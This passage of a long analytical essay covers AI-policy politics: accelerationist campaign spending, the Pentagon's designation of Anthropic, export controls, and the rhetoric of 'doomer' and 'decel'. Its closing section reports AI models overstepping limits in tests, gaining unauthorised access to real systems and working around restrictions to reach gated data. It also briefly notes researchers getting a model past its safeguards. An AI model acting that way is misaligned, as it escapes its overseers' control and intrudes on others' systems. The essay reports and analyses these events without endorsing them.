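The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted his law. Both networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million supporting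 the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Campaign spending isn't central control, since opponents can spend too and voters decide, but it fits dynamism less well when it works by intimidation. The campaign finance researcher Rick Claypool compares the AI networks to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that built up a huge reserve and used it to punish unfriendly candidates. If legislators drop a bill because they fear such a fund, nobody learns whether the bill would have worked. So far the AI networks haven't been very frightening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

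### What Andreessen Horowitz means by "American dynamism"

Andreessen's firm, a16z, also uses Postrel's word "dynamism" in the name of one of its investment practices, American Dynamism. The firm's *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, January 2022) defined the term as investing in companies that "support the national interest", and its examples included defence, manufacturing, education and housing. Katherine Boyle, who coined the term, said in Noahpinion's interview *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist* that it covered fields traditionally left to government. The firm's current profile of her, *Katherine Boyle*, gives more weight to defence, reindustrialisation and American strength, and doesn't mention housing or education.

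Kabaservice asked Postrel how this differed from her own idea. She answered that "American dynamism" had come to mean technology for national security and law enforcement, "the Palantir part of the world". She didn't object to it, because she considered these services essential and thought military purchasing, with its endless forms and contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, needed more dynamism. At a conference in Austin, she had heard Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and intelligence chief, describe how decisions had slowed down over his career until nobody could make one, because people were trying to avoid mistakes.

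A start-up that builds a cheaper drone than an established contractor is doing what Postrel admires. But the national interest is a specified outcome, and one government decides what it requires and buys most of the drones. Competition is open only if that government chooses suppliers on merit. In June 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, appointed Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders. According to *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026), Andreessen's firm has invested billions in companies that the board's advice could affect. The appointment is legal, and he may give excellent advice, but not all investors in rival companies have a seat on the board.

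The firm also wants help from the state. a16z's *American Dynamism* urges pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to pay for a "generational rearmament" of American industry, with government support. Those funds would be investing the savings of people who might have chosen something else.

### Tariffs, visas and a share of Intel

In her 1990 article, Postrel predicted that trade and immigration would be among the issues that most sharply divided dynamists from their opponents. By that standard, the second Trump administration has been strongly stasist. It raised tariffs on most imports in April 2025, took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that August, and imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers in September. When Kabaservice suggested that the enemies of the future were now in the White House, Postrel said, "Yes indeed, very much so." She is from Greenville,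 South Carolina, where Michelin and BMW built factories after the textile industry declined. She complained that the administration pretends such factories, which depend on international trade, don't exist.

Andreessen and Musk helped elect Trump, but they didn't necessarily want all of this. Musk defended visas for foreign engineers in December 2024, and in April 2025 he called Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, a moron. An accelerationist could fairly say that American voters had two candidates to choose from and that AI policy mattered most.

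Rivalry with China is another defence, since a country that can't make advanced chips depends on countries that can. This is a respectable reason to support Intel, but it doesn't explain why the government should own part of the company, which gives officials a financial interest in Intel beating its competitors. It is an even worse defence of the visa fee, because China also wants the engineers it applies to.

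### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon that ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons without human oversight. Hegseth later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the formal designation was much narrower, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. OpenAI soon reached its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured the same safety terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

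Ball, who had left the White House by then, was furious. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that he called the episode part of a "death rattle of the old republic". He argued that the government had restricted private property before, but that threatening to destroy a company for refusing its terms was new.

Musk was on the other side. His company xAI had just agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok for all lawful purposes, and that week he wrote that Grok had to win or people would be ruled by an "insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI". Boyle clashed publicly with Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger; most rationalists sympathised with Anthropic. In *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us about the politics*, the journalist Max Read thinks that Musk, Lonsdale and their allies had been pressing the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. He infers this partly from Hegseth's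 use of Musk's favourite phrases and partly because a Palantir executive had told the Pentagon about an awkward question from Anthropic. This evidence is suggestive, but Hegseth had his own reasons to be angry. Neither Andreessen nor Verdon seems to have taken a prominent public position, although Verdon's "separation of AI and state" would be a good reason to oppose the designation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended it by arguing that a private company shouldn't set the military's rules, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). He has a point, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But his argument is a reason to buy from another company. The administration also sets conditions. Its Action Plan called for models that pursue "objective truth", as Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy* notes.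 A buyer and a seller who dislike each other's conditions can normally stop doing business, but Hegseth used his announcement to tell thousands of other companies whom they could deal with.

The announcement gives stasist answers to two of the four questions, those about who decides and about permission. One of Anthropic's legal challenges has provided some correction. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that in August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. A better argument for the designation than Michael's is that an army should worry about a supplier that could change how its software behaves during a war. But that wouldn't justify cutting the company off from a contractor's civilian business.

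### Export controls and Trump's change of course

Sacks wanted looser controls on selling AI chips to China, while Anthropic wanted stricter ones. Both appealed to rivalry with China. Sacks thought America would do better if the world, including China, depended on American chips, and Anthropic thought the chips would help China catch up. Looser controls fit dynamism better, but the version Trump adopted in December 2025 was far from a free market, since Nvidia could sell its H200 chip only to Chinese customers that officials approved, and the government would take 25% of the revenue.

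Chau's nationalism went further. In From the New World, he complained that European and British regulators were trying to control American models, and demanded that foreign AI partnerships be based on "European obedience" to American terms. A dynamist could join him in resisting foreign regulators but would have little reason to want America to exert that control instead.

In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to AI models themselves, barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign, it shut the models down for everybody. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and got a model to reveal some software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report, said the information was more useful to defenders than to attackers. Sacks defended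 the government and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

Sacks had earlier said that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "hamstrung" American companies. The order required developers of the largest models to report their test results, so Techdirt understates it by treating it as a request for voluntary testing, but it gave officials no power to withdraw a model. Anthropic said the demonstration Trump's officials had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. That weakens a defense Sacks might offer, that Trump's officials had a demonstration while Biden's were guessing about future dangers.

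The shutdown was part of a wider shift away from light regulation, which Trump had promised in an order he signed in January 2025 with Sacks beside him. The Information reports that powerful models such as Mythos later alarmed bankers and intelligence agencies and upended that agenda. In May 2026 the administration planned to test advanced models before release. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* pointed out that this resembled the Biden administration's approach, and 404 Media called Trump a "decel president". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes accelerationists as losing influence and notes that Sacks had left his post for a seat on a scientific advisory council.

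Accelerationists still had some support from Trump in June 2026, when the White House was trying to get state AI laws overridden. But the president they had backed promised light regulation in January 2025, then his officials forced a new model off the market in June 2026, and companies can't plan when policy changes like this.

### Inconsistency, compromise or a different belief

| Measure | Accelerationist supporters | Outcome or process | Who decides | Permission or answering for harm | Correction |
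| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models | Andreessen, Horowitz, Sacks, Ball | Open process | Many developers | No permission needed | Yes, but nobody can recall copies |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Sacks | Open process | Congress, for every state | General law afterwards | States couldn't test their own AI laws |
| National rulebook | Leading the Future's donors | Open process | Congress | Depends on the rulebook | Through Congress |
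| "American dynamism" | Boyle, Andreessen, Horowitz | The national interest | Investors, with government as the main customer | Contracts | Rivals can win the next contract |
| Designation of Anthropic (2026) | Split: Ball opposed it | Unrestricted military use | The Pentagon | Contractors need official approval | Courts |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 (2026) | Sacks | National security | The federal government | Permission first | Little, without published evidence |

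A stasist answer in this table doesn't prove that a supporter is inconsistent, because the supporter may have accepted something they disliked to get something they wanted more. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted Trump to revoke Biden's order, which he did on his first day in office, and they may have supported him despite disliking his tariffs. Techdirt argues instead that they always wanted access and power. Their relative quiet in 2026 fits either account, since investors who deal with the government have good reason not to insult it.

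Sacks's defence of the Fable shutdown is harder to explain as a compromise, because he didn't call it a regrettable concession in exchange for better policies elsewhere. He used the safety argument that he had rejected when a Democratic president made much smaller demands. That is inconsistent unless the government had secret evidence of a serious danger.

Boyle's case is different, because she never promised an open-ended future. She has said since 2022 that her aim is to serve the national interest, and a16z's *American Dynamism* calls the practice a bet on America. The historian Quinn Slobodian makes a similar argument about the industry's leaders. In Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, he says that they want "state symbiosis", in which the government depends on their companies for services it can no longer provide for itself. His main example is Musk, though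 he concedes that SpaceX cut the cost of reaching orbit by more than 90%, the kind of result dynamists hope for from competition. His argument is less convincing for Andreessen and Altman, about whom he offers much less evidence. But if he is right about Musk, it was a mistake to expect Musk to oppose powerful governments, since he has no reason to object to the state's size as long as it buys his rockets.

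## How "doomer" and "decel" are used in argument

Accelerationists' two favourite insults for people who want rules on AI are "doomer" and "decel". A doomer expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and a decel, short for "decelerationist", wants to slow AI down. People often use the words interchangeably, although one describes a belief and the other a goal.

### Where the words came from

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. Barry Popik, who researches the history of words, found that it caught on in 2005 in an online forum about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon begin to decline permanently. In February that year, one member asked the others to rate the forum's best writers as optimists, moderates or doomers. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought it was "all over for the human race".

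Some members liked the name "doomer", and one started a thread called "Being a happy doomer". Another rejected a fellow member's claim to be a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. By that standard, many of the people accelerationists call doomers aren't doomers, since they spend their time campaigning for laws.

The word later also came to describe a personality. Wiktionary's *doomer* traces this sense to an internet meme, one of a family whose names for types of people end in "-oomer". The cartoon doomer, who appeared on the forum 4chan in 2018, is a depressed young man with a cigarette and no hope of a career. So the word already suggested both a forecast and a gloomy character when the argument about AI became widespread.

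"Decel" is newer and comes from e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, argued against "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" in his July 2022 notes but didn't use the short form. By October 2023 the economics writer Noah Smith had devoted a Noahpinion post to it, *Don't be a decel*, in which he called it derogatory slang. Émile Torres presumes it is also a play on "incel", a name for men who resent being unable to find a sexual partner, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The variant "safetycel", which Santiago Cortés listed in *E/acc rising* in December 2023, supports this.

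"Safetyist" is politer. Nadia Asparouhova used it in The New Atlantis as a name for people worried about AI safety, but it also recalls "safetyism", a term used to complain that modern society puts safety above everything else. She wrote that accelerationists use "decel" for anyone with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. Her best example was the comfortable employee of a large technology company, who may have no opinion about AI policy.

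Both insults reached a much wider audience in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Hardly anyone outside the board knew why, and many commentators explained it as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Emmett Shear's appointment as interim chief executive made this more believable, since he had said in September that he wanted AI development to slow down a lot. But Helen Toner's explanation, that Altman wasn't consistently candid, doesn't involve the speed of AI development.

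Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (July 2024) defined a decel as someone who expects grave trouble from how fast AI and other inventions are advancing and who thinks "progress should be deliberately slowed down". This is much milder than the insult, since Cambridge doesn't mark the word as derogatory and its definition includes a reason for wanting to slow down. Smith uses the word more broadly, to include people who may neither expect such trouble nor want to slow progress. He wrote that most decels wouldn't think of themselves that way, but that their attitudes end up working in that direction.

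### A belief and a policy

Someone can be a doomer without being a decel, or the other way round.

| | Wants AI slowed down | Doesn't want AI slowed down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks catastrophe is likely | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt | Someone who thinks a pause would only help less careful developers |
| Doesn't think so | A resident who votes against a data centre to keep electricity cheap | Marc Andreessen |

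A critic of a doomer has to show that catastrophe is unlikely, while a critic of a decel has to show that slowing down would do more harm than good, which could be true even if catastrophe is likely. A critic who treats the two words as synonyms can answer the easier point and seem to have answered both.

"Doomer" is also vague about probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% may both be called doomers, although the first expects things to turn out well.

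### Putting different people under one name

Smith's post is an example of merging. He begins with the campaign against Covid vaccines, whose members denied well-measured facts, then turns to people who oppose solar power despite its falling price, and finally to the public's worries about AI, which he says are mainly about jobs. He is right about the vaccines, and his statistics are convincing. But no such statistics existed for what AI would do to employment, and someone who fears losing their job may want help finding another without wanting to slow anything down. By calling all three groups decels, Smith makes the worries about AI look as baseless as the claims about vaccines.

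He also dismissed the fear of extinction as the screaming of "a few online 'rationalists'". A commenter pointed him to a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed that May.

Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale merges two groups when he describes e/acc as a response to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to produce and consume less, whereas many AI safety advocates want enormous economic growth and are afraid of losing it.

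David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly posted on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, Sacks says doomers predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave every rival behind. He replies that five American companies were competing closely and that their models were becoming more specialised. He later adds that predictions of huge job losses are also overhyped.

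Some safety advocates predicted a rapid take-off, and close competition was fair evidence against the version in which one leader pulls far ahead. But a person can fear AI without expecting that. Competing companies could each build a system they can't control, and a terrorist could misuse a model only slightly better than its rivals. It was also early to treat the question as settled, because AI has since taken over a growing share of AI research, which is how a take-off would begin. Sacks himself feared a "marriage of corporate and state power", and Daniel Kokotajlo, whom most accelerationists would call a doomer, fears almost the same thing.

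Critics of the AI industry also use "doomer". Accelerationists think doomers threaten AI companies, while these critics think doomers help the companies by distracting everyone from present harms. Ten days after Altman's dismissal, Cory Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight* that effective altruists "are doomers", and that they were nearly indistinguishable from accelerationists because both groups believed in superintelligence. He compared their belief to expecting that breeding faster horses would produce a locomotive.

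The horse comparison is less convincing now that systems built by adding more computing power and data do professional research. Doctorow's grouping makes sense if the only question is whether superintelligence is possible, but it puts people who want to ban superintelligence together with people who want it as soon as possible. The target is also larger and more varied than the name suggests, because effective altruism includes many people who work on malaria or farm animals, and Geoffrey Hinton became worried about AI without joining it.

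Doctorow was drawing on Molly White's Citation Needed essay *Effective obfuscation*, which was more careful. White uses "effective altruists" and "AI doomers" as names for the same side, but warns in a footnote that people define AI safety in contradictory ways and that the vast majority of those who care about responsible AI aren't effective altruists. Few people who repeat the labels include that caveat.

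### Treating a forecast as a symptom

In June 2023 Andreessen Horowitz published Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Journalists summed it up as an attack on "doomers", a word in the headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). His targets thought that AI might kill everyone. Andreessen asked them good questions about what their testable hypothesis was and what would prove it false. He then said that their position was so extreme that he would do something he normally wouldn't and "question their motives as well".

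Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI rules into Baptists and Bootleggers, after two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists believed in the ban, while the bootleggers profited from it. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his warning that the bootleggers usually win, because they get regulations that protect them from competitors. That is a reasonable worry about any licensing law. But he also argued, on the site of his firm a16z, that the fear of AI was a moral panic and that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational". On that view, if his opponents failed to answer his questions, they would seem to confirm that they were irrational, when the questions might only have been hard.

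Brian Chau went further in 2025, writing in From the New World that the forecast *AI 2027* was grounded more in "severe mental illness" than in reality. In that scenario, published by Kokotajlo's group, an AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Chau also argued that research fields usually reach a point where discoveries become rarer, and that AI research was already getting harder faster than the tools were improving. Rapid progress since then has made this argument much less convincing, but it did address the forecast, and the remark about mental illness added nothing to it.

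A person's temperament can be relevant. Someone who has predicted ten disasters that never happened deserves less trust about the eleventh. But this criticism is about their record, and anyone who makes it has to list the predictions.

### Turning a condition into opposition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known reply to the "doomer" label in a podcast interview on 30 July 2025. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he gets very angry when people say, "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." People who say this treat wanting to slow AI down as if it followed from a doomer's beliefs.

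According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said he would want everyone to slow down a lot if AI became much more powerful while the methods for controlling it stayed the same. He was warning people so that they could improve the methods and wouldn't have to slow down. He also said that his father had died of an illness shortly before doctors found a treatment that raised the cure rate from 50% to about 95% within three or four years. For that reason, he didn't think he needed accelerationists to explain the harm delay can do.

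A good reply to Amodei is that a company that already leads the field can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller one. Nvidia accused him of lobbying for such rules. But that accusation concerns his commercial interests, and it would be equally serious if he were optimistic about AI and never mentioned catastrophe.

In the same interview, Amodei used the word himself. "People call me a doomer. I'm not, but there are doomers out there," he said, meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build advanced AI safely. He called their arguments "gobbledygook". His description fits a few people, such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control superintelligence. But it oversimplifies the view of Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, much as Amodei had complained that others oversimplified his own. Yudkowsky wrote in his *Time* essay that people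 could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new science. Like Amodei, he makes a conditional claim, though he thinks the condition is much further from being met.

Journalists can use "doomer" broadly without meaning any insult. Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. People who want constraints could hold that view and still expect a well-regulated AI industry to do a great deal of good. By this definition, supporters of California's disclosure law could be doomers.

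"Decel" has the same problem. Todepond's *e/acc towards what?* complains that accelerationists think people like him want less acceleration, when those people are asking what everyone is accelerating towards. Vitalik Buterin makes the same distinction with d/acc, which would speed up some technologies and not others. The TechCrunch article that Cambridge quotes, published three days after Altman's dismissal, says that decels still want to build new AI but "just want to be more careful about it". That describes many safety advocates fairly, but it is a strange use of the word because "decel" then covers nearly everybody except accelerationists.

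### Marking who belongs

People also use labels to show whose side they are on. By late 2023 many technology workers had put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and one Twitter user called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Santiago Cortés quotes the design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot, who thought the labels appealed to people who wanted to feel they were doing something good and had a common enemy. The Independent reports that e/acc supporters felt no need to agree on every point, and that what they opposed mattered far more.

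This helps explain why the insults remained in use despite the founders' more careful statements. Asparouhova quotes the message in which Bayeslord, Verdon's co-founder, defended safety research but said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Because the movement agreed with its opponents about the value of safety research, it needed another way to distinguish itself from them.

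Some people in the safety camp have adopted the word "doom" themselves. They ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe, and Liron Shapira, who takes that danger very seriously, named his podcast *Doom Debates*. Adopting an insult makes it less hurtful, but it may also put off people who would listen to a warning about AI and don't want to join a group called "doomers".

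### Labels aimed at accelerationists

The name "accelerationist" came from a critic. The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys (2025) says in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that he coined "accelerationism" more than ten years earlier, for a movement that hoped technology would carry people beyond capitalism. Roger Zelazny had used a similar word in a 1967 novel. Verdon and Andreessen, who want more capitalism, adopted the name with pride. Few people are proud of going slowly, which may be why nothing comparable has happened to "decel".

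Opponents of accelerationism now use its name as an accusation. In a Canadian parliamentary exchange (openparliament.ca, *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?*), a member described effective accelerationism as the mantra of Andreessen and Yann LeCun that everyone should leave AI to regulate itself. The label fits LeCun poorly. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, opposes rules on research, but he has supported rules on particular products and doubts that today's language models will lead to the superintelligence the movement wants to hasten.

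*Effective X* (Language Log, 2023) reports a more damaging joke by Shear, who said that effective altruists and accelerationists are mostly the same people and differ only on "whether or not humanity getting wiped out is a problem". The joke is partly fair to Verdon, who has no special loyalty to biological life. It is unfair to Andreessen, who expects AI to save lives and thinks the extinction story is wrong. Shear treats a disagreement about facts as indifference to death, much as Andreessen treated such a disagreement as irrationality.

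TESCREAL, the acronym that Timnit Gebru and Torres use for a group of futurist movements, has drawn a similar objection. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in Asterisk, accepts that the term can help outsiders see assumptions that insiders no longer notice, but criticizes Torres for treating anyone who holds one of the ideas as if they held them all. Safety researchers have also complained about shorter insults. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects examples from ethics researchers, who have called the fear of extinction a fetish, a religion and "wishful worries".

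By calling Trump a "decel president", 404 Media used the term against the people who had made it popular. According to a summary on the news site Techmeme, the reasons were a brain drain and tariffs that hurt technology companies, not any fear of AI. Trump never said that progress should slow down, so he isn't a decel by Cambridge's definition, but he could be one by Smith's, which looks at the effect of what people do. The headline is wrong about Trump's beliefs, but it is a good joke about accelerationists, who had judged everyone by their effects except the candidate they backed.

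### Is "stasist" any better?

Hardly anyone calls themselves a stasist. Virginia Postrel uses the word for people who would be surprised to be grouped together, and she writes that essentially all current social criticism is stasist. Smith similarly uses "decel" to group opponents of vaccines, solar panels and AI.

Her word "stasist" is still more useful than "decel". She says what a stasist believes, so someone accused of being one can argue that the definition doesn't fit. She separates technocrats from reactionaries, who want different things. She exempts some people, as she did the Luddite weavers, and she classes some powerful enthusiasts for technology as stasists, which an accelerationist looking for enemies would be unlikely to do. Ezra Klein's cheerful acceptance of "technocrat" suggests that at least part of her vocabulary is descriptive.

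But a careful definition doesn't control how people use a word. If "stasist" caught on online, it would probably come to mean the same thing as "decel". That is another reason to apply it to proposals rather than people, so that supporters can answer without defending their character.

### Does "doomer" name a real coalition?

The best defence of these labels is that the people they describe work together. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money comes from a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder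 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She puts the total above $1 billion.

A name for a network with shared funders, conferences and many beliefs conveys useful information, and it would be silly to forbid one. The camp's own name, "AI safety", isn't neutral either, because anyone who opposes it sounds as if they want AI to be dangerous. Bristow and colleagues also point out that using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased police program isn't a safety problem for the people it affects.

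The evidence doesn't prove what Sacks wanted it to. Buterin is one of the donors, and he distrusts central control of AI. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation and by far the largest funder, told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that the foundation also wanted to realise AI's benefits. People who share a source of money have something in common, but they don't necessarily want the same law.

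Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He took the difference as evidence that the donors' propaganda had worked. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise technology their government favours. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the donors' main subjects. If he is right, the billion dollars spent on warnings of extinction had surprisingly little effect on what worries the public. In August 2026, Amodei blamed ordinary people's broader distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, Fortune (2026) reported.

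Chau offers a different defence, based on history. In From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, he calls the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s "nuclear Doomers" and says that they promised sensible guardrails but delivered what amounted to a fifty-year ban. He overstates it, since American regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, but the opponents did make building far harder. If people who ask for modest rules regularly end up with a ban, a name for them could be a helpful warning. Chau would have to show that this happens regularly, and count the cases where modest rules stayed modest. Instead he concludes that anyone who thinks progress is good must regard some people as "a fundamental moral evil".

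### What nobody has measured

Most of the evidence about how "doomer" and "decel" are used consists of examples. Cambridge's note shows that its editors had noticed "decel" by July 2024, but they didn't say how often people used it or meant it as an insult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found very few attacks between ethics and safety researchers, but they studied academic papers, where few people would write "decel". A count of posts on X from 2022 onwards, sorted by speaker and target, would show whether the OpenAI crisis spread the words or only brought them to journalists' attention.

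There is even less evidence about their effect. Bristow and colleagues cite political science research which suggests that sorting people into opposed groups makes stereotypes and destructive conflict more likely. That is a good reason to be wary, but the research wasn't about AI. Researchers could test the labels fairly easily by showing everyone the same proposal for independent audits, telling one group that it came from a "doomer" and another that it came from an engineer, and comparing how many people in each group supported it. The label might have little effect on readers who have never heard of e/acc, because they may not know that "doomer" is meant to put them off.

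## Why the same categories give different answers

People who accept Postrel's definitions still classify the same proposal differently, so dropping words like "doomer" and "decel" wouldn't end the argument over who is a dynamist. They disagree about whether anyone can correct AI's mistakes, whether a temporary restriction counts as stasis, and whether to judge a proposal by its supporters' attitude, its rules or its effects.

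### Can people correct AI's mistakes afterwards?

In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares this with a 1946 calculation in which physicists concluded that such a bomb couldn't set fire to the atmosphere. He is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. Scientists could learn from the lithium mistake, but even people who valued trial and error couldn't have relied on it for the atmosphere, because a mistake there would have left almost nobody alive to learn from it.

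Society has been able to recover from AI's failures so far, though the people they harmed have not always been able to. The disagreement is about whether society will be able to recover from future failures.

### Manheim's reply to Toner

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, agrees with Helen Toner that the division between dynamism and stasis is important. But he thinks people who argue about progress often confuse building things with transforming the world. Building more houses or power stations gives a country more of something people already understand, and the effects are mostly predictable. Manheim thinks this is almost always good and that governments block it too often. AI and synthetic biology, however, may change many parts of life at once, in ways nobody can foresee. In his view, accelerationists who praise both kinds of change and Luddites who distrust both are making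 the same mistake of confusing them.

His reason comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Two companies might agree to test their AI carefully, even though either would gain by secretly skipping the tests. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can punish the other's cheating later, so the agreement may hold.

Some invented numbers show how a new technology could break it. Suppose each company earns 3 a year while both keep the agreement, 5 in a year when it alone cheats, and 1 a year once the agreement has collapsed. Keeping it pays if the chance of another year's dealings is at least:

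(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 50%

If an invention raises the reward for cheating to 11, the chance has to be at least (11 − 3) / (11 − 1) = 80%. Companies that had good reason to trust each other before the invention might no longer have it.

Manheim worries even more that people won't know the new payoffs. Someone throwing a die doesn't know the result but can plan using the odds. People facing a transformative technology may not know what they stand to gain or lose, or whether others think they are playing the same game.

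Earlier technologies also changed what countries and people could do. Once countries had nuclear weapons, strong borders no longer protected them, so they came to rely on threatening to destroy any attacker. Cars let young couples get away from watchful neighbours, and Manheim thinks this indirectly brought about the sexual revolution. He notes that changes in weapons once took decades or centuries, which gave countries time to settle into new arrangements.

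Manheim therefore replaces Bostrom's urn with a landscape that many people explore at once. Most steps change little, but some open up several very different routes. Machine vision, for example, makes mass surveillance possible but not inevitable. A few steps lead to irreversible outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The faster people move, the less time they have to work out new rules before the landscape changes again.

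Postrel's own rules can be used to argue against rapid AI development, because the lasting commitments and competing sets of narrower rules they call for take time to set up. The fishers of Alanya spent more than a decade working out their rota, and they could not have finished it if the boats, the fish and the buyers had changed completely every year. Freedom for AI companies may therefore conflict with dynamism in the rest of society.

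Manheim wants a culture that celebrates building but treats smarter-than-human AI as a collective decision, so that the people most willing to take risks can't decide alone. He wants this rather than better planners, but he doesn't explain how everyone would decide. A social norm might restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but restraining the others would take an enforced law, which would bring back much of the technocracy he hopes to avoid.

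### How a dynamist can answer

A dynamist can use Manheim's example of the car against him. Nobody looking at an early car could have predicted the sexual revolution, so nobody could have recognised in time that the car was a transforming technology. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can't predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. If Popper was right, an authority that has to separate building from transforming will often get it wrong. Its mistakes will be hard to notice, since nobody sees the inventions it prevented.

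Stable rules don't require stable technology either. Contract law survived railways, telephones and the internet because most of it doesn't depend on what people are trading. People can also change the game they are playing, and Manheim accepts that adding a way to enforce promises makes cooperation easier. Insurers and auditors can add that enforcement for AI without a central plan.

People also learn things from experience that they can't learn by planning. According to Nielsen, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in fifty years, as manufacturers learned from crashes. An AI company that kept every model in the laboratory until it was perfect would miss what it could have learned from millions of users.

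This answer works very well against anyone who wants officials to approve each powerful invention, but much less well against the burning-atmosphere scenario. If nobody can predict the next discovery, as Popper argued, then nobody can promise that people will survive it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to change the economy, think society will have time to adapt. Nielsen is less confident, because superintelligent AI might find new dangers a hundred times faster than people do, while institutions would still respond at their usual speed.

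### What happened in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 support the dynamist view that people can find mistakes and fix them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 when it disclosed this on 30 July.

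Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the government agencies whose websites Claude had used, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

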